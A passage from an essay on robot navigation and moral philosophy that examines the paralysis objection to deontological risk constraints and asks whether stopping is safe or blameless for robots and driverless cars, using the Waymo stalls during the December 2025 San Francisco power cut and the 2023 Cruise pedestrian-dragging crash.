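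Each session included about an hour of walking, so there was roughly one such occasion every 28 minutes. These occasions were unevenly spread, with 22 of the 39 coming from the two sessions that had the most alerts. Not all of them were freezing in the strict sense. Some of the obstacles may have blocked the way for anyone, and the robot could give several alerts about the same crowd.

Other trials report no freezing, but they are small. Zhu and colleagues sent their robot across a busy museum floor 20 times, often past around ten people, and saw no collisions or freezing. Even a robot that froze or collided on one crossing in ten would have about a 12 per cent chance of completing 20 crossings without doing either. A team member also had to hold the robot's handle throughout, so visitors were making way for a person as well as a machine. *Following Is All You Need* (2025) reports that a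 robot that picks people to walk behind travelled along a 150-metre campus corridor, with more than 40 encounters, without getting stuck.

*Deploying SICNav in the Field* (2025) describes a test in which the robot covered more ground, travelling 6.73 kilometres in nearly one hour and 51 minutes. Its operators took over about once every nine minutes indoors and once every 83 seconds on pavements. These takeovers do not measure freezing, since the researchers attribute many of the pavement ones to the robot's inability to detect downward steps. The robot also had only two or three people in view on average. *Robot-Assisted Group Tours for Blind People* (2026) describes a tour of a crowded science museum in which the researchers steered their robot by remote control, partly because they did not expect it to follow a guide reliably through the crowd.

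Commercial robots also freeze, though none of these studies counted how often. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, filmed two models of cleaning robot for six hours in a large European airport. One robot was sweeping by an empty gate when a plane began to unload. It drove into the stream of passengers and got stuck behind a luggage trolley, and a cleaning supervisor had to drive it away. Another stopped in front of two groups of travellers, though it had time to get out of their way, then set off again just as they were walking round it. Self-driving cars hesitate in similar ways.

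Brown and colleagues picked out encounters that seemed noteworthy, either because they went wrong or because they went smoothly, and they say that the robots moved without trouble much of the time. Their clips can't show how often encounters went wrong, because they were not trying to measure performance. They also found that the cleaners preferred to run the robots at night, when the gates were quieter. If an airport's own records show few stoppages, the staff's timetable might therefore explain this as much as the planner does.

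## The objection that constraints on risk forbid nearly every act

The paralysis objection starts from what looks like ordinary caution. If nobody may kill an innocent person whatever good it would do, it seems natural to add that nobody may take a chance of doing so. The argument then runs:

1. Some kinds of act are wrong whatever their consequences.
2. An act with any chance above zero of being one of those kinds is also wrong whatever its consequences.
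3. Almost every act has some such chance.
4. Therefore, almost every act is wrong.

Step 2 is the zero-risk rule. Lee-Stronach calls it Positive Probability and calls the result the Paralysis Problem.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, illustrates step 3 with promises, which Kant held we must always keep. Anything a person does this afternoon has some tiny chance of breaking a promise she made years ago and forgot, so the zero-risk rule forbids it. The rule also forbids staying in bed, since she may have promised to be somewhere. Because it leaves her no permissible option, not even keeping still, "paralysis" is a slightly misleading name.

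Huemer grants that other constraints may be somewhat less demanding than an absolute duty to keep promises. But the objection works even if step 3 has exceptions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out, even if someone could be certain that doing nothing would break no constraint, the zero-risk rule would still forbid her to drive a friend to the airport, which is too demanding.

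### Where to draw the line

An absolutist who wants to keep step 1 has to replace step 2 with something else. Let p be the probability, on the agent's evidence, that an act is of a forbidden kind. Huemer sees three possible rules:

| Rule | The act is wrong, whatever the benefits, if |
|---|---|
| Zero-risk rule | p > 0 |
| Certainty only | p = 1 |
| Risk threshold | p > t, for some fixed t between 0 and 1 |

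The certainty rule avoids paralysis, but it makes the constraint useless because hardly anything is certain. An executioner who thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that the prisoner was guilty would be free to weigh the benefits of hanging him.

Huemer's main example is a criminal court. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. A court can never be certain of guilt, so it can convict people only if it accepts less than certainty. A court that does this will almost certainly punish an innocent person eventually, and the people who set it up know this. An absolute ban on knowingly punishing the innocent therefore seems to rule out criminal courts.

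### How the result depends on the model

Absolutists can also try to build the constraint into the value of each outcome and tell the agent to choose the act with the best expected value. Whether this leads to paralysis depends on how they do it. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) compares two common models.

The simpler model gives a violation infinite disvalue, so that no finite amount of good can make up for it. If g is the good that the act would do, its expected value is

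p × (−∞) + (1 − p) × g = −∞

for every p above zero. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone then comes out exactly as bad as killing someone for certain. If every option carries some risk, all of them tie, and Barrington concludes that all of them are equally permissible, including those certain to violate a duty. So the agent is not paralysed. She may do anything she likes. Only if one option were completely free of risk would the model require her to take it.

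The other model ranks duty strictly above everything else. The agent first compares her options by their risk of a violation, and considers the good they would do only to break ties. Philosophers call this a lexicographic ranking because it works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters match. If driving a friend to the airport has a ten-in-a-billion chance of killing somebody and staying at home has a nine-in-a-billion chance, the agent must stay at home, however much her friend needs the lift.

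Shelly Kagan described this predicament in *The Limits of Morality* (1989). In the passage that Barrington quotes, agents have to stay "huddled in the corner, not daring to move", and try not to breathe too loudly. Unlike the agent in the promise example, Kagan's agent has a permissible option, the one that carries the least risk, but she usually has no other.

Lee-Stronach defends the strict ranking with a formal proof that it meets several conditions of adequacy. One condition is that some acts that carry risk are permissible. The ranking would meet this condition even if it permitted Kagan's agent only to crouch in a corner, because crouching also carries some risk. The proof therefore doesn't show that the ranking permits anyone to leave the corner.

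Lee-Stronach also defends the ranking on moral grounds, suggesting that the value of doing good may depend on not doing wrong in the process. On this view, happiness that we secure by torturing a child has little or no moral value. This is plausible when the wrong is terrible and certain to occur, but it is harder to believe that an extra one-in-a-billion risk cancels the value of a lift to the airport.

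A less strict model puts a ceiling on the value of good consequences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 units, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. The model therefore forbids any act that is certain to kill an innocent person, whatever the benefits. A 5 per cent risk of killing counts as only −50, so saving enough people can justify it, but no benefit can justify a risk of 10 per cent or more. This model keeps the absolute constraint and leaves people free to drive. The ceiling creates a difficulty, however, because once a plan saves enough people, saving another thousand adds almost nothing. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that absolutists must explain why a benefit to one person should count for less because others benefit as well.

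Huemer prefers to give up absolutism. He gives the reason against a forbidden act some large but finite weight W, so that a probability p of committing it has weight pW. If killing one person weighs as much as failing to save a thousand, a one-in-a-million risk of killing weighs as much as a thousandth of a life. This makes everyday risks easy to justify, but it also justifies killing one person to save more than a thousand.

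### Constraints on intention only

Another reply narrows the constraint so that most acts have no chance of breaking it. The doctrine of double effect distinguishes harm that someone intends, as an end or as a means, from harm that she foresees as a side effect. An absolutist can limit the constraint to intended harm to the innocent. A driver who cannot be sure that she won't hit anyone can apparently still be sure that she doesn't intend to. If so, she can accept even the zero-risk rule and still drive.

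Huemer raises two difficulties. One, which he takes from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, is that people may have unconscious intentions, so nobody can be completely certain what she intends. Huemer suggests that the absolutist could respond by restricting the constraint to conscious intentions.

He considers the other difficulty more serious. Sometimes an agent intends to harm a particular person but isn't sure that the person is innocent. A soldier may have an enemy in his sights who is probably a combatant but possibly a civilian. Defenders of the doctrine must decide how probable innocence has to be before the shot is absolutely wrong, and the possible answers are again any chance, only certainty, or some threshold in between.

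A defender might reply that the constraint covers only acts in which the agent means to harm someone innocent *as* innocent. The soldier doesn't mean to do that, so his shot would not violate the constraint, but neither would bombing a city to frighten an enemy into surrender, which is the standard example of what double effect forbids. Huemer imagines the pilot arguing that he didn't care whether the people below were innocent, and that his plan would have worked just as well if they had all been soldiers. To condemn the pilot, the doctrine must consider what he had good reason to believe about his victims, which makes probability relevant again.

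The doctrine of double effect removes much of the original objection. The rest applies to people who harm others on purpose without being sure that the people they harm are liable to it, such as soldiers, judges and executioners, but not to ordinary drivers. But the absolute constraint then no longer protects anyone from harm that others foresee but don't intend, so a separate principle has to limit how much of that harm people may cause.

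Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, also bases constraints on intentional action, but he argues mainly against treating a risk of killing as a fraction of a killing. In his view, "do not kill" governs a type of act, and risk changes which act the agent performs. He imagines a truck driver who could take a short cut across farmland where children often run about and can't be seen from the cab. Driving across is wrong. But in September, when a strictly enforced rule keeps children away from the harvest, a driver carrying food to famine victims may be required to cross, even though he still can't be certain that the fields are empty.

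Like Lee-Stronach's two torture cases, this implies that step 2 doesn't follow from step 1. But the September drive still needs its own rule, one that explains why the harvest makes such a difference. Tenenbaum himself accepts that permissibility can depend on how likely an act is to cause a given result, and denies only that the deontologist must multiply that likelihood by a value.

### A fixed risk threshold

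A risk threshold seems the natural compromise, but any particular number looks arbitrary, since nothing seems to favour 0.1 per cent over 0.2 or 0.01.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) raises a problem that remains whatever the number is. Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless someone with a rifle shoots that skier dead. The shooter's moral theory requires her to kill deliberate attackers in defence of others but absolutely forbids her to kill someone who endangers people by accident. She can't tell which kind of skier each one is.

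Suppose that the threshold is 5 per cent, and that each skier independently has a 3 per cent chance of being innocent. She may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − (1 − 0.03)² = 5.9 per cent

so she may not shoot both. She might answer that she should judge each shot separately. Jackson and Smith then give her a single bullet and good enough aim to kill both skiers with it. That one shot exceeds the threshold, so whether she may kill them would depend on how many bullets she uses.

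Huemer states the principle that the threshold violates: if it is permissible to do A whether or not you do B, and permissible to do B whether or not you do A, then it is permissible to do both. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases in which doing one act changes what the other will do. For example, a bomb-disposal officer might be able to make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but set it off by cutting both. Shooting one skier has no such effect on shooting the other.

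An absolutist could still insist that the acts are morally connected, because the first shot uses up most of the risk the shooter is allowed. Over a long series of acts, this brings back paralysis. Suppose a court convicts only people whose chance of innocence is one in 20,000, a thousandth of the 5 per cent threshold. After 1,025 convictions, the chance that it has punished at least one innocent person is just under 5 per cent. The next conviction would take it over the limit, so the court must stop.

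It is also unclear whose acts should count towards the total. If everyone's acts count, each jury needs stronger proof than the one before because of verdicts it had no part in. Huemer points out that if each person counts only her own acts, jurors in the same trial might need different standards of proof. A juror who had once convicted a defendant with a 4 per cent chance of innocence might now need 99 per cent certainty, while a new juror would need only 95 per cent.

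Lee-Stronach shows that the problem affects any rule that permits some risky acts, forbids others, and judges each by its own riskiness alone, whether it measures riskiness by probability, expected harm or variance. If the moral value of each act is independent of the others, enough permitted acts add up to a forbidden one. An absolutist could insist that there is one correct way to divide behaviour into acts, but would have to justify the division on other grounds.

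Some absolutists go further and ignore every outcome that is sufficiently improbable. Barrington objects by imagining two commanders, Boris and Doris, who each want to test a missile with a 0.4 per cent chance of going astray. Both ignore any possibility below 0.3 per cent. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 civilians, so he may not fire. If Doris's does, it will hit either a building with 99 people or one with 101, and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of being hit. She ignores both possibilities and fires. A threshold on the total probability of killing a civilian would treat the two commanders alike, so this objection applies only to rules that discard possibilities one at a time.

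### A separate threshold for each person

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they apply the threshold to the risk of violating each person's rights, not to the agent's total risk of wronging anybody. They reason that a constraint protects individuals, so what matters is what each of them could object to. Each skier has only a 3 per cent chance of being an innocent victim, so on their view the shooter may kill both, with one bullet or two.

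This also permits the court to hold trials, since each defendant faces only a one-in-20,000 chance of undeserved punishment, however many trials there are. It should permit most driving too, because an ordinary journey puts no particular pedestrian at much risk.

It does not solve the problem when several risks fall on the same person. Two acts that each give her a 3 per cent chance of a rights violation are still each permissible alone but forbidden together. Huemer thinks such cases are less common and perhaps less troubling. His stronger objection assumes a threshold of 10 per cent and concerns a soldier in a just war who can choose between three tactics. Any of them would end the war and save many times more lives than it took.

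| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Innocent deaths to expect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.1 | Forbidden |
| Bomb a building of 500 people, who are either all civilians or all combatants | 10% | 50 | Permitted |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million civilians | 10% | 1,000,000 | Permitted |

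The per-person threshold works well for the small, scattered risks of daily life but gives terrible results for large ones. If the soldier can only shoot the brother or destroy a city, the rule requires him to destroy the city. A defender could add a limit on the total number of innocent people likely to die. But if that limit didn't rise with the number of decisions people made, it would eventually rule out courts again.

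### The long-run harms of ordinary acts

In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) reach a similar conclusion without assuming absolutism or the zero-risk rule. They assume only that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit them. Most critics of consequentialism accept both assumptions.

The argument begins with a drive to the supermarket. The driver slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of milliseconds can decide which sperm fertilises the egg, and so who is born. One short drive may not change any conception, but there is a significant chance that it will. If it does, the new person will affect other people's lives and conceptions, and the effects will spread with each generation.

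Some of these effects will be deadly. According to figures cited by MacAskill and Mogensen, the average American motorist has three or four road accidents in a lifetime, and three in every thousand accidents are fatal, which is roughly one fatal accident for every hundred motorists. They expect a single act to cause and avert hundreds or thousands of fatal accidents, and perhaps eventually millions.

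The deaths averted don't cancel out the deaths caused, and MacAskill and Mogensen show why with the example of a sealed box containing a pair of enchanted dice. Anyone who shakes the box gets a dollar. A total below the average saves a life, and any other total kills someone. People who hold the usual view about harm would say that nobody should shake the box, and MacAskill and Mogensen think that a trip to the shops is a similar gamble.

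They then compare driving with sitting at home. The driver has no idea which choice will lead to more deaths in the distant future, so she should expect the same number, N, either way. If she drives, she causes those deaths. If she stays at home, she merely allows them. With w₁ as the weight of the reason against causing a death and w₂ as the smaller weight of the reason against allowing one, the extra reason against driving is

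N × (w₁ − w₂)

If causing a death counts twice as heavily as allowing one, and N is 100, driving to buy milk is as hard to justify as allowing another 100 people to die. The driver should therefore try to do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen find this conclusion absurd and take that as evidence against the assumptions about harm that lead to it.

The benefits cancel out in this comparison because she should also expect the same number of them either way. This assumes that a benefit she brings about does not count for much more than one she allows. MacAskill and Mogensen defend this assumption with a case in which someone can use a single vial of medicine to save one person or leave it for a stranger who will use it to save five. That person should leave the vial for the stranger, so doing the saving oneself can't matter very much.

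They consider three ways of excusing the driver and find a problem with each. The first is that she may ignore effects nobody could foresee. If that means ignoring anything below some fixed probability, she could press a button that has a small enough chance of killing one person, and could still press it after learning that it might kill a million. The second is that she isn't responsible for what other people freely choose to do, but it seems wrong to sell weapons to a brutal dictator even if he would otherwise buy them from someone else. The third is that the chain of causes is long and obscure. But if someone presses a button on a mysterious machine, and this sets off millions of hidden mechanisms that kill a member of the audience, whoever pressed the button has killed that person.

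Some of these replies are stronger than others. The arms dealer knows what the dictator will do with the weapons, and the person who presses the button knows that someone will die, but the driver doesn't know that any particular person will be harmed. The cases show that intermediaries and complicated mechanisms don't excuse harm that the agent can predict. They are weaker evidence that she is responsible for harm when any alternative was just as likely to lead to it.

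### Ways out of the Paralysis Argument

MacAskill and Mogensen's solution is for people to devote themselves to improving the very long-term future, for example by making human extinction less likely. The expected benefits would then be on the same scale as the unforeseeable harms. But this permits only acts that serve that aim, and they accept that "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". They add that consequentialism is just as demanding.

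The Effective Altruism Forum post *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* argues that this would not free anyone from paralysis, because anything that makes a long human future more likely also makes a long and terrible one more likely. If reasons against causing harm are much stronger than reasons to do good, even a small added chance of suffering on that scale should rule out trying to make a long future more likely.

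The post also suggests that the benefits of ordinary acts may greatly outnumber the harms, enough to outweigh them even if each harm counts for more than each benefit. That would be a good answer to the argument from the dice, but not to the comparison with staying at home, because the driver should expect the same surplus of benefits from staying at home.

It also suggests that some acts only change how a harm comes about. If a driver cuts off a man on his way to rob a bank, the robbery happens a few minutes later and goes slightly differently, but she has not harmed the people in the bank. Similarly, the stranger she delays would have had a child anyway. The comparison works less well when the victims change. The bank's staff would have faced a robbery either way, but the new child might grow up to run over a pedestrian who might otherwise have lived to old age.

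The doctrine of double effect offers another way out. The blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) credits David O'Brien with suggesting that constraints should cover only harms that people intend or use as a means. A shopper whose trip leads to deaths centuries from now neither intends those deaths nor uses them as a means. But the post points out that many deontologists want a stronger constraint. They also think it wrong for a rescuer to drive over one person who is blocking the road to five others, even though the rescuer doesn't intend the death and gains nothing from it. A constraint that covers the rescuer seems to cover the shopper too, unless the two cases differ in some other way.

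*The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) proposes that doing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it when the behaviour, judged beforehand, doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm. The rescuer greatly increases the risk to the person on the road. The shopper is as likely to help any given distant stranger as to hurt them, so the special reason against doing harm does not apply.

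MacAskill and Mogensen had anticipated a related reply. They imagine a town that could buy an ambulance whose computer prevents it from stopping for a pedestrian if a greater number of people inside would die as a result. Everyone in the town would be safer with this ambulance, but MacAskill and Mogensen think most people would judge it wrong to buy it. Each resident would be less likely to die overall but more likely to be run over by an ambulance, so whether the 2023 proposal permits the purchase depends on how it counts risk.

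To help the shopper, the proposal also has to apply person by person. Her drive doesn't raise the risk to anyone in the distant future, but it slightly raises the risk to pedestrians along her route, and she still needs some other justification for imposing that risk.

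## Whether stopping is safe or blameless

If the Paralysis Argument is right, the driver should stay at home. A robot that can find no acceptable path usually stops where it is. Both responses assume that keeping still needs no defence. For a robot, this means assuming that a stationary machine endangers nobody, or at least that nobody is to blame if it does. Driverless cars on public roads have tested the first assumption. The second depends on whether the people who build or operate a stopped machine do harm or only allow it.

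### Why designers fall back on stopping

A planner needs a forecast of other people's movements to justify moving, but little more than the robot's braking strength to justify stopping. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) base a proof on this. Their robot accepts a new movement only if it could still stop in time. It therefore always has a safe option, because if it finds no acceptable movement in the next cycle, it can brake along its current path, which it checked one cycle earlier.

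They call the property they prove passive safety. It requires the robot to be at rest if a collision happens:

v ≠ 0 → distance to every obstacle > 0

where v is the robot's speed. To guarantee this, the robot may speed up only if its distance from the nearest obstacle is greater than

v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

Here b is the robot's braking power, A its maximum acceleration, ε the longest time between decisions, and V the top speed of anyone nearby. The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is how far a person could walk towards it while it brakes. The last term allows for the robot speeding up until its next decision and for the extra braking this requires.

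Suppose a robot is moving at one metre per second, can brake or accelerate at one metre per second squared, and decides ten times a second. If people walk at up to 1.5 metres per second, the robot may speed up only when nobody straight ahead is within 2.5 metres. About 1.8 metres of that is there in case the person walks directly at the robot. If the nearest person is one metre away, the robot may speed up only while moving slower than about 0.37 metres per second.

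The passive safety rule doesn't use probabilities. It covers anything a person might do below the speed V, so it gives a firmer guarantee than a collision limit, but it also makes the robot move very slowly in a crowd. A robot that never leaves its charging dock also satisfies the rule, because the rule applies only to moving robots. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove separately that a robot can obey the rule and still reach its destination in suitable conditions.

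Passive safety also puts most of the burden of avoiding a collision on everyone else. As Mitsch and colleagues put it, a robot may still "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places", for instance right in front of a cyclist who has no time to brake. A stricter property, passive friendly safety, rules this out. It requires the robot to leave a moving obstacle at least

V²/(2bₒ) + τV

in which to stop, where bₒ is the obstacle's braking power and τ its reaction time. A cyclist who rides at five metres per second, takes a second to react and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared needs ten metres. If she has that much room and rides into the robot anyway, Mitsch and colleagues hold her to blame.

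Both properties concern only collisions. A car that stops across the only road to a hospital satisfies even the stricter property if approaching drivers have room to brake, although it may keep an ambulance from reaching its patient.

### The minimal risk condition

SAE J3016, the engineering document that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't complete its trip. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the term overstates how safe that state is. The condition is a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, but the remaining risk need not be the lowest available.

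This leaves open where the car may stop, which could be a lay-by or the middle of a junction. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has argued for four years that the definition needs a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count. On his view, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not may fall short of what the standard calls level 4, at which a car has to manage its own fallback. It would arguably belong at level 3, at which the car can still rely on a human to take over.

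### The San Francisco power cut

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car first asks remote staff to confirm that it may cross, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had few cars on the road, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

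The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports no notable trouble in the first few hours. But at about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and the answers slowed. Some cars stayed at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

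According to the same filing, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not go on without outside help. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. The county's transport authority, the SFCTA, counts at least 63 retrievals. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this seems to confuse stops with cars.

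Waymo adds that not all the stops happened at dark signals. Some cars may have been stuck behind other vehicles or in ordinary congestion, where a human driver would have had to wait too. Its figures therefore give an upper limit on how often the wait for confirmation caused a long stop, and they don't show how long each car was in the way.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the agency and the city's fire, police and emergency departments, focuses more on the disruption the stops caused. It lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

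Fire department records identify three cases in which a Waymo car interfered with an emergency response:

- At the burning substation, a car blocked traffic, and firefighters had to spend time moving it so that more crews could get in.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm met a disabled car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- A car blocked a fire engine on its way to another fire. A dispatcher who had called the company's emergency line was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first told driverless car companies to avoid the area.

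Dispatchers called that line 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The delays came on a day when the fire department received 58 per cent more calls than average.

The filing gives no outcome for the ambulance's patient, so we can't tell from it whether the delay made a medical difference. The SFMTA also acknowledges that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. But the three cases are specific enough to show that a stationary car can put people at risk without touching anyone.

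### Stops from caution and stops from faults

A car may stand still because its designers programmed it to wait when uncertain, because it has misread the scene, because it can't get a response from support staff, or because other vehicles have boxed it in. These causes need different fixes, and public accounts often don't distinguish them.

During the power cut, the company's rule made some cars ask staff before crossing, and short waits became long ones because the staff were overloaded. If the staff had answered promptly, hardly anyone would have noticed the rule. But this explanation fits some cases better than others. Firefighters found the car at the substation soon after 2:20 pm, more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, so a backlog is unlikely to have caused that stop. The ambulance and the second fire engine came upon stopped cars after the surge began, but the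 city's records don't establish why those cars had stopped.

The company's accounts also describe a slightly different problem from that of the freezing robot in the dining hall. Waymo's cars had a procedure for crossing a dark junction, but some of them lacked permission to use it, and raising a collision limit would not have given them that permission. People in the street would have had trouble telling the difference, because in both cases a machine stood still where a person could have gone on.

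Seven months later, in a letter of 8 July 2026 to developers of driverless cars, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) described a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. It had documented cars that blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters, drove straight into active emergency scenes, or failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

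The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called the inability to deal with such situations a "functional insufficiency" and refused to treat emergency scenes as rare exceptions. He told developers to expect meetings by the end of the month to present their solutions. The letter does not name any company or give the number of incidents. TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* cites a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six cases up to March in which emergency workers had to take control of a Waymo car.

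Driving into an emergency scene and blocking the way to one are opposite failures. If designers made their cars halt at any sign of something unusual, fewer would drive over fire hoses, but more would stop in front of fire engines. Better recognition could reduce both problems by helping cars pull over for an approaching ambulance and stay behind a police cordon.

Designers still have to correct both kinds of error. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a Waymo car that tried to overtake a rolling roadblock, in which a police car weaves slowly across a freeway to hold back traffic. California regulators banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026 after this and other incidents. Waymo then issued a recall to correct how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person is directing traffic.

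### The Cruise collision

Designers can have a car pull over before it stops so that it isn't left in the road. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car that did this badly worsened a pedestrian's injuries.

A car with a human driver hit a woman crossing the road and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Koopman, the taxi was still travelling at about 30 kilometres an hour when it struck her. It ran over her and stopped less than two seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, with the woman underneath, and dragged her about six metres at up to 12 kilometres an hour.

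The taxi's software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. It had also lost track of the pedestrian, although a camera showed her legs throughout. An error in the car's map helped set it moving. The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 30 metres, but a wheel lost traction and began to spin against her body, so the software slowed the car to a halt.

Cruise designed the car to pull out of traffic after many collisions and to stay where it was after others, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on the defect. Pulling over makes sense after a scraped door because it keeps the road open for others, including ambulances, but it was the worst thing the car could have done with a person underneath. Passive safety forbids a robot to move while it is touching someone, but a planner can apply that rule only to people it has detected.

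Remote staff might have prevented the dragging, since they received a video of the crash within seconds and could see the pedestrian on the bonnet. But the taxi was already pulling over by the time they connected to it. Koopman argues that after such an impact the taxi should have needed their approval before moving.

General Motors recalled all 950 Cruise cars and changed the software so that they would stay still in similar cases (Krisher, 2023). Two years later, Waymo's cars had the kind of rule Koopman wanted, but for dark traffic lights rather than crashes, and the company responded to the power cut by making them send requests less often. The two corrections are compatible, because there is a strong reason for a car to stay put when it may have just hit someone, but usually not when it is at a dark junction. But they leave little support for the idea that either stopping or moving aside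 is safe in itself.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Suppose a patient dies of a heart attack while the ambulance waits behind a stalled driverless car. A car has no duties, so the moral question is whether the people who built it, chose its fallback action and put it on the road harmed the patient or merely allowed him to die.

Whether a stop does harm or only allows it matters because moral constraints usually apply to doing harm. Most people who accept a strict prohibition on killing accept a much weaker duty to save lives. If a stop only allows harm, the prohibition doesn't apply to it, and designers may use it as a fallback even when it has terrible results. But a stop that can do harm must meet the same standard as any other movement the robot makes.

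A good reason for exempting inaction is that people can obey any number of prohibitions on killing at once by not killing anyone, but nobody can save everyone who needs help. If failing to prevent a death were as strictly forbidden as causing one, each of us would break the rule constantly. The exemption also permits an agent to do nothing, for example by staying in bed, when all her other options are risky, because the zero-risk rule then covers only what she does.

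The stalled car seems to fit this defence. It didn't cause the heart attack, and the patient would have been in danger even if the car had never existed. In that respect its owners resemble a passer-by who doesn't stop to help.

However, a passer-by who doesn't help leaves the patient no worse off than if the passer-by had been somewhere else, whereas the car prevents someone else from helping. If a man stands in a doorway and knowingly refuses to let a paramedic past to a patient, "he merely failed to help" is a poor description of his conduct, even if he keeps perfectly still. So the difference between doing harm and allowing it can't be whether a body is moving.

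A defender of the exemption could answer that the man in the doorway knows about the patient, and that nobody would accuse him of killing if he had fainted there. This is fair, but the defence then rests on ignorance or inability rather than inaction, and someone who had run into the paramedic by accident could offer the same excuse. The excuse also weakens once a dispatcher has told the company that its car is in the way.

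The defender might instead point to entitlement. If the man is standing in the doorway of his own house, and the paramedic only wants a short cut to the house next door, refusing may look more like withholding help. On this view, a person allows harm when she withholds something that belongs to her, but does harm when she obstructs something that others are entitled to use. That counts against the stalled car, because it is on a public road and a permit to carry passengers there doesn't include a right to keep an ambulance waiting. NHTSA also reminds developers that human drivers who impede emergency workers can face fines and even jail. But the law punishes some omissions too, so these penalties don't settle whether obstruction counts as doing harm.

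Timing also poses a problem for the exemption. If a car brakes in front of an ambulance and stays there, the car seems to have done something to the ambulance. If it stopped a minute before the ambulance turned into the street, it is merely staying where it is. The patient is equally badly off in both cases, and the same instruction from the same designers produced both results, so it would be strange if a strict prohibition covered only one of them.

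### The operator's part in a stop

The strongest reason to reject the exemption for robots is that someone put the machine there. A company sends a car into traffic, programs it to wait when in doubt, and decides how many people will answer its requests. Even if the car's staying still at 5:30 pm is an omission, it results from these actions. Similarly, a person who digs a pit in a path can't defend herself by saying she was at home when somebody fell in.

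This argument is stronger when the operator can foresee the harm. Waymo had some warning in San Francisco. According to the SFMTA, during another emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without an effective response, until the mayor sent a text message. A power cut that darkens a third of a city is unusual, but Waymo knew that its cars could request help at dark signals and that a large power cut would darken many signals at once.

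Still, the argument can rule out too much. Almost every car on a crowded road slightly delays some ambulance, and the people who drove into San Francisco that evening also added to the congestion. If every contribution to a delay counted as doing harm, and doing harm were subject to the zero-risk rule, nobody could drive. The company could avoid doing harm only by keeping its fleet in the depot. The exemption for stopping was meant to answer the paralysis objection, but the objection would then apply to deploying the robot at all.

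The 2023 proposal that ties the constraint to increased risk offers a partial solution. If Waymo's cars make the roads safer, as the company maintains, each resident might be less likely to be hurt overall but more likely to wait for an ambulance blocked by a robotaxi. In MacAskill and Mogensen's example, buying an ambulance would similarly make a town safer overall, but the ambulance would run over more people. If buying that ambulance would be wrong, a good safety record doesn't by itself excuse the deaths that a fleet causes in a new way.

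A more modest conclusion avoids this dispute. An operator that puts a machine in a public place has a duty to get it out of the way when it becomes an obstacle, and this duty is stricter than a stranger's duty to help. Ordinary drivers already accept something like this when they pull over for a siren. The duty doesn't require a guarantee that no car will ever stall, so operators can still run their fleets. But designers can't choose stopping as a fallback without also planning for what happens after the machine stops.

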